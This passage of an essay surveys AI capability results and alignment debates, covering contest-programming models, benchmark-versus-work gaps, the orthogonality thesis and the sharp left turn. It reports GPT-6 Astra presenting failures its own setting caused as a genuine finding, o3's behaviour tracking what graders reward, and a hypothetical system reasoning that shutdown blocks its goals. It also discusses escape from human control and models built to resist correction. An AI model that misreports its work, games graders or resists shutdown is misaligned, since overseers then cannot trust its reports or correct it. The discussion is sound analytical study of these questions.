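This method is useful well beyond the contest. A programmer could use it to check a delivery schedule or a tax calculation, if a slow, simple solution exists. The selection procedure for o1-ioi was much more specific to its goal, because it had to make the best use of a fixed number of submissions to a hidden set of tests. It would be of little use to an engineer working on a program without such a limit.

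OpenAI's result supports Sutton's argument for general methods, but it doesn't show that a model can become an expert programmer without practice in programming. The advantage of o3 over o1-ioi was that it needed no strategy designed by humans for this contest, and OpenAI attributes o3's skill to large-scale reinforcement learning.

Hand-built strategies continued to help less capable models. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download. Their system generated many programs, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and submitted programs from each group in turn. Grouping reduces wasted submissions, because two programs that behave identically will probably pass or fail together.

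Specialised training was also still worthwhile in 2026. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes a complete process for turning language models into contest programmers. The process uses a large collection of contest problems, artificial examples of reasoning, reinforcement learning that rewards the model for writing programs that run correctly, and a procedure for improving answers during the contest. The researchers tested the resulting models on the 2025 and 2026 contests. A team without access to the strongest general model can therefore narrow some of the gap by specialising, much as Wu's hand-written Go features reduced the computation KataGo needed.

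### High scores on tests, uneven results at work

By late 2026 the leading general models scored at or near the maximum on many tests, including some designed to be unfamiliar. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98 percent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model in interactive environments it has not seen before. The model could also browse the web, write software and operate a computer. But people who gave such models ordinary work still found that performance varied widely from task to task.

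OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks by themselves, affect the company's own research. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without human help an estimated 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25 percent of the time when writing code to run finished models and serve them to users.

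A gap this large could mean that the agents had much less relevant knowledge of the second task, or that the task was harder for people as well as machines. The cipher experiments avoided this ambiguity by comparing tasks of nearly equal difficulty, but OpenAI's researchers were choosing tasks to get their work done. The same problem affects comparisons over time. Success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, but OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents.

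Comparing two models on the same tasks avoids some of this problem. If models differed only in the strength of one general method, the stronger model should be ahead on everything, apart from small chance variations. If one model leads in mathematics and another in software, task difficulty can't explain it, because both models faced the same tasks.

A language model that leads in one subject may trail in another. The research group Epoch AI found this when it divided its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. The gap in software was small, but a different set of tests gave a similar result for OpenAI's next model. In *Evaluating Recent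 Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on 206 tasks from 11 fields, such as chip design, finance and biology, but judged it bad at software engineering.

Even "software engineering" covers several skills, such as carrying out long tasks at the command line. The software company MindStudio reports that on a test of such tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored about 57.9 percent and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent.

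Epoch AI also tried the models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results as they would a colleague's, with 100 percent meaning that Epoch could hand over the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65 percent. The researchers would have rejected or revised any work at that level.

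A model can have most of the skills for a task and still fail. When GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models, it set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22 percent of the runs could not return an answer. It ran the experiment and analysed the data, but it did not recognise that its own setting had caused these failures, and it reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities.

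In November, Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026). None of the six met the standard for an Epoch employee, not even the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why a model's test scores can differ from its performance in real work. Test designers often choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for a particular test, which can raise the score much more than it improves related skills. In the October exercise, the models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at open-ended ones that required judgement.

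The range of tasks that models can handle is changing, however. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Its staff now use AI for part of that work.

### One general method or very many lessons?

A language model might be a modern version of the "big switch", a collection of specialists with a mechanism for selecting the right one. Its training covers so many subjects that it would rarely lack a specialist for a task. This would explain why GPT-4 could use one cipher but not a closely related one, and why two leading models have different strengths.

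Success on the renamed planning problems is harder to explain as the work of a collection of specialists. When Gemini 3.1 Pro solved a problem in a domain it didn't recognise, it had no familiar names to select a specialist with, so it had to work out what the actions did from their formal descriptions. A collection of specialists could do this only if one of them specialised in following unfamiliar rules, and that specialist would amount to a general method.

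The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest the same. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels. He also said that leading models had become better and more efficient at exploring unfamiliar environments. A model that had only stored answers to particular problems would have done badly. But a model could learn general habits for exploring puzzle environments without becoming equally good at, say, managing a project. According to MindStudio, the ARC Prize team called the result a step change in interactive reasoning specifically and cautioned that a near-perfect score does not prove general intelligence.

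Training on many tasks can produce a general method. A shift cipher with 26 letters has 25 possible shifts. A model could store a separate table of 26 letters for each shift, 650 entries in all, or it could learn to count back by whatever number the user gives. If nearly all the training examples used a shift of 13, one table would do almost as well as the rule, and the model might learn nothing more. If all 25 shifts were equally common, a single table would fail on 96 percent of the examples, so the model would have to learn either the rule or all the tables. Similarly, the CoinRun agents learned a different goal when a small number of their training levels had the coin in a different place.

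Broad training probably matters because it makes general procedures more useful than collections of special cases. It also supplies the knowledge that these procedures need. This would fit both the improvement on renamed problems and the limited transfer from mathematics to tables.

It may also help explain why open-ended work has improved more slowly. A program can generate thousands of mathematics problems, check the answers and reward the correct ones. Writing a program that recognises a clear graphic is much harder. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 to design one and gave it many examples of the organisation's style, it produced a graph cluttered with too much information. Epoch's own designer, given the same task, made a simple chart.

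## What the evidence implies for the orthogonality thesis and for alignment

*AI alignment* is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of the concern behind it starts from the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If the thesis is true, we can't assume that a very capable system will have good goals. The thesis is easily confused with the claim that one finished system can switch goals, which most of the retargeting experiments tested.

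### A claim about possible minds

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and "final goal" to mean something an agent wants for its own sake. These narrow definitions protect the thesis from some objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony on a Tuesday over mild pain on any other day. Even if this is irrational, the man could still be an excellent planner, and so intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Similarly, there may be moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, but a system could plan very well without being able to understand them.

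Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be less efficient will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs 20 years to check what its goal is can't function. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use, and argues that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal. He does not try to show that intelligence and goals can vary freely "in any dynamical sense". His thesis would hold even if none of these agents could change its original goal.

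One of his arguments uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Someone could attach it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would query the Oracle about each of its options and choose the one that best served its goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why nobody could build such an Oracle. The combination is a factored agent with the Oracle as its world model. However, it could choose only among options the human-level AI came up with, so perfect prediction alone would not make it a brilliant inventor.

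Armstrong comes closer to runtime separability when he considers threats. A person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost any task, and the gun doesn't change their intelligence. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* uses a reward instead. If aliens paid a million dollars for every paperclip, people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. People can take on strange goals without losing their general abilities, but someone who has never studied accounting will do the accounts badly even when threatened.

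Arbital also states a strong form of the thesis, that an agent with a given goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. AlphaZero offers some support for this, since the same method learned three games. The CoinRun agents show that training may not produce the intended goal, even if a capable system could have any goal.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to the usual argument for existential risk, which combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. They argue that the claim about control requires general intelligence, while the orthogonality thesis requires a purely instrumental kind, so the two premises cannot be combined. A defender could reply that instrumental skill is enough for both. Bostrom says a system could fall short of philosophers' standards of rationality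 and still be powerful enough to strongly influence the world.

### What flexibility costs

Millidge's *orthogonality is expensive* concerns the ability of one system to change goals. Its argument has four steps:

1. A system that can take on any goal must learn and store information that its present goal doesn't need.
2. It must give up algorithms that exploit the structure of one kind of problem.
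3. It must not store answers for situations that recur under one goal if this makes it less able to pursue others.
4. These requirements are expensive, so a system with one goal, or a few similar ones, does better to specialise.

Millidge concludes that full flexibility is one end of a range of trade-offs and that most systems will end up elsewhere on that range. He thinks the shape of this trade-off will help determine whether the future contains one general AI system, several, or very many small specialised ones.

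The results for Meta Motivo support the fourth step, since agents trained separately for each reward outscored it. The second and third steps are weaker. A planner that uses relaxed plans exploits structure that every goal in its domain shares. DENDRAL and Soar stored specialised rules and also kept their general methods, so the rules took memory but did not make the systems less flexible.

*orthogonality is expensive* also presents the trade-off as a consequence of the *no-free-lunch theorem*. David Wolpert and William Macready's 1997 version, the best known, applies to search methods that learn how good an option is only by trying it. All such methods that never repeat an option perform equally well on average across all possible problems, if each problem has the same weight.

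Suppose there are three closed boxes, each of which may contain a coin, so there are eight possible arrangements. Whatever order you open them in, you find a coin on the first try in four arrangements, on the second in two, on the third in one, and never in the remaining one. No strategy can improve on this. But if you know that the left box is always empty, you do better to start with one of the others.

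The theorem gives little support to the claim that flexibility about goals greatly reduces competence. Most of the problems it averages over have no pattern to exploit, whereas an agent that changes goals usually stays in the same world, which has many patterns. For example, the roads to the airport and the roads to the station belong to the same network. A factored agent also receives its goal directly, so it can calculate how good a route is without driving it. The theorem does show that a method can beat blind search only if it suits the problems it is used on. That is a reason to expect competence to require knowledge, as Lenat and Feigenbaum argued, but not separate knowledge for each goal.

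Zheng and colleagues' theorem about forward-backward representations supports Millidge better, because it shows how much memory an agent needs to store exact answers for every possible reward.

A commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that *foundation models*, which learn from broad collections of data such as internet text, are an exception. They are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given that data, including most goals that people have. This weakens the first step of the argument. People with all sorts of goals wrote the text, so a model that learns to predict it needs information relevant to all of those goals, including information that would be useless to an agent with one reward. The exception has limits, since GPT-4 was much worse at a cipher that few people use than at a popular one.

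The same commenter thought that this flexibility would be greatest before developers rewarded a model for outcomes, though some of it would probably remain afterwards. Another argued that if flexibility is hard to achieve, a system will be easy to align with goals that fit its training and hard to align with others. A chatbot would readily learn to pursue friendly conversation, and an agent trained to win long games would readily learn to seek power. Alignment could then get harder as developers train models to plan over long periods. Højmark and colleagues' results are consistent with this worry. They found that as reinforcement learning went on, o3's behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

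Even if Millidge is right that flexibility about goals takes more computation, a system that can pursue only one goal is still dangerous if that goal is harmful.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and design

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether an AI might improve itself so quickly that a single project could overtake the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought it might. Hanson, who had worked in AI research, disagreed, citing the field's history. He agreed with Lenat that a system's abilities depend less on a clever architecture than on how much knowledge it has. If competence comes mostly from accumulated knowledge, a single insight is unlikely to give one project such a lead.

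Yudkowsky replied that the statements in Cyc hardly counted as knowledge, and that fairly small differences in brain design had given humans an enormous advantage over chimpanzees. In 2017 he cited AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, as evidence for his side, because it had become superhuman with a simple design and no human games. He added that progress had been even faster than he expected. Hanson answered that a better method for one narrow task shows little about how many methods a general intelligence needs. In 2023 Hanson still thought it unlikely that one AI would suddenly take over.

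Language models partly support both sides of the debate. They need a huge amount of content, as Hanson expected, but they acquire it through a fairly simple learning procedure instead of the hand-written entries that Lenat relied on. The debate was mainly about how fast AI would advance and who would control it. It did not settle whether the content serves one goal or many, and on either side's view, a project with a large store of knowledge could use it for a bad goal.

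### Can a simple goal survive?

The orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and goals as separate dimensions. Jessica Taylor disputes this in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). As *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) summarises her view, an agent doesn't divide neatly into beliefs that change as it becomes more intelligent and values that stay the same. Some of its values depend on its concepts and its model of itself. For example, someone who wants to please a river spirit has to revise that goal after learning that the spirit doesn't exist.

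*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, goes further and argues that we shouldn't expect a system that keeps improving itself to retain a simple goal from its training, such as making paperclips. Among agents that compete and improve themselves, lumpenspace argues, those that value intelligence and keeping their options open will have an advantage. The post also accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence doesn't make a system kind.

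The paperclip maker is supposedly at a disadvantage because it must continually keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its understanding of physics changes, and resist changes that would make its motives more useful in competition. But the post doesn't estimate how large this disadvantage is. Checking whether something is a paperclip seems easy compared with running an industrial economy, and a paperclip maker could value intelligence as a means of making paperclips. Bostrom argues that many agents with very different final goals would have reason to protect those goals, since an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has it later. He also lists exceptions, for example that an agent might drop part of a goal that takes many resources to store and is unlikely ever to matter.

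According to the post, a system with a simple goal might win early and then suppress all competition, but staying in control would require great intelligence. This may be true, but it doesn't show that the winner's goal would change. A commenter offered ants as another counterexample, because they are enormously successful without much intelligence.

There is little direct evidence. The post names results that would count against its claim, such as finding that increasingly capable models keep their exact training targets even when their concepts change greatly. Brown and Young's maze agents still favoured features of their first goal after training on a second, which shows that old preferences can persist. But those agents did not improve themselves or compete with one another.

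### Finding the search and changing its target

If a trained system contains a general search procedure, an engineer might align it by changing what the search aims at. Wentworth calls this "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It requires the system to have an internal concept that matches the intended goal, such as what the user wants, and a search that can accept new targets. Engineers would find both using *interpretability* tools, which reveal what happens inside a network, and then connect the search directly to the concept.

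This would remove the *inner alignment* problem, in which a system learns a different goal from the one its training rewarded, but not the *outer alignment* problem of choosing the right goal. Wentworth doubts that the method is robust enough for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

Commenters argued that a system that can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations can't search through 10<sup>100</sup> plans, so it needs rules of thumb to suggest a few good ones, and those rules may suit only the old goal. One example was Stockfish with the new goal of maximising the number of pawns it ever has. Its rules for recognising winning moves would help little, and its stored endgame results would be useless.

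Wentworth replied that a system can generate rules of thumb for a new goal by solving an easier version of the problem, as classical planners do with relaxed plans. He also expected many rules to depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the target is a rough estimate of the remaining distance, wherever the target is.

Wentworth pointed out that people retarget their own searches all the time. Over two years, one colleague had to house 13 people at two days' notice, handle neighbours' complaints about a party and ship books abroad in time for Christmas. But he granted that most people seem to spend most of their time acting on stored habits. One critic came to accept that the method could work on a system that calls a general search for each subproblem, but still expected real systems to rely more on knowledge tuned to their training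 and less on search.

The experiments with small networks support both sides. Mini and colleagues could redirect a maze agent, though not reliably. The Sokoban network's planner accepted new arrangements of targets but had no separate setting for its preference for short routes. Partial retargeting is therefore possible even in networks not designed for it. Neither experiment showed a network pursuing a very different goal as competently as its original one.

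### Which generalises further?

Soares argues in *A central AI alignment problem* that an AI's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment. He expects that some system will eventually become good at subjects far beyond its training, such as bioengineering, while the good behaviour it learned in training breaks down. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

His main reason is that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and plan well, because those lessons have a simple logical structure. Competent systems should therefore come to reason in similar ways. Their goals could still differ, because nothing comparable makes them adopt the goals people want. A capable system also has reasons to work around its training. For example, a system trained to accept being shut down may realise that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its goals. *some reasons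 alignment doesn't generalise well* adds that neural networks' tendency to learn simple patterns helps intelligent behaviour generalise more than it helps behaviour that follows human values.

Soares compares this with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire. When people became intelligent enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms. Pope (2023) rejects the analogy in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. An animal learns a lot during its life, but almost all of that is lost when it dies, and evolution changes the next generation only slightly. AI training keeps what the system learns, so the sudden jump in human abilities may have had causes that don't apply to AI.

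Millidge makes the opposite claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He gives five reasons:

- The reward models that judge a language model's replies are often small additions to a much larger network.
- A cautious system can treat anything it is unsure about as bad, but a system that has to act can't avoid uncertainty so easily.
- Checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
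- People are much better at judging outcomes than at bringing them about.
- Young children know what they want long before they can achieve it.

He also thinks that a model learns human values almost for free, because people write about them so much.

These are good reasons to expect AI systems to understand what people value. Soares could accept all of them, because his concern is whether a system will act on that understanding. He wrote in advance that success at answering moral questions would not reassure him. Millidge grants that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in a system that acts partly from learned habits. He also warns that a strong policy could find and exploit flaws in a weaker reward model.

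In CoinRun, the agent still avoided hazards while ignoring the coin, which is a small example of what Soares describes. The result is also a problem for Millidge's view of judging, because the agent's critic valued the end wall and hardly responded to the coin. But the critic learned only from the game and its reward, whereas a language model can learn about values from a vast amount of human writing.

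Two OpenAI experiments show that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations a language model is trained on. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and caution. The model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests than one given the same amount of ordinary training, and the average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, while three showed a significant decline. In the second experiment the added conversations were all about health, yet the model also improved on 17 tests unrelated to health, including tests of cheating in code. This broad improvement from narrow training looks like the reverse of emergent misalignment.

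The other experiment found much less. For OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), researchers took models between pretraining and reinforcement learning and trained one on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs and another on the same number about badly behaved ones. The models differed as expected on multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, but their average scores on realistic agent tasks were not significantly different. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about badly behaved AIs behaved better. The contrast suggests that rewarding good conduct works better than supplying stories about it, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

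Neither experiment tests Soares's prediction directly, because he expects alignment to look good until a system becomes much more capable. He acknowledges that this makes his view hard to check in time. *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* tries to reconcile the two positions, partly by distinguishing what each assumes about supervision. Millidge's argument is more convincing if people or reliable reward models keep checking a system's behaviour as its abilities grow, and Soares's is more convincing if the system acts alone in situations that nobody has judged.

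### Who gets to change the goal

A system that is easy to retarget is easier to correct, but it is also easier to misuse.

| Way of changing behaviour | Access needed | Correction | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction in a prompt | Ordinary use | Tell an agent to stop a harmful task | Ask for toxic text |
| Further training | The weights or a training service | Reward honesty and caution | Train on dangerous medical advice |
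| A change to internal activations | The weights | Weaken a malicious trait | Strengthen the same trait |

The last row describes persona vectors. Qureshi compares them to an internal dial in notes on a podcast episode with the researcher Owain Evans. Any improvement in using these vectors to correct a model also makes it easier to corrupt one.

Developers may be able to make a model harder to change in some directions than in others. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that their model resisted prompts that pushed it toward harmful behaviour, but users could still steer it toward good behaviour. It also kept more of its alignment after training on inaccurate and unsafe medical replies. They have not yet established what caused this resistance. If a similar method worked for harmful traits, a malicious developer could use it to build a model that resisted correction, and a developer's own mistake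 could become harder to fix.

A company that keeps a model's weights private can let customers give the model instructions but refuse them other kinds of control. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with enough computing power can use all three methods, and the company can't take the copies back.
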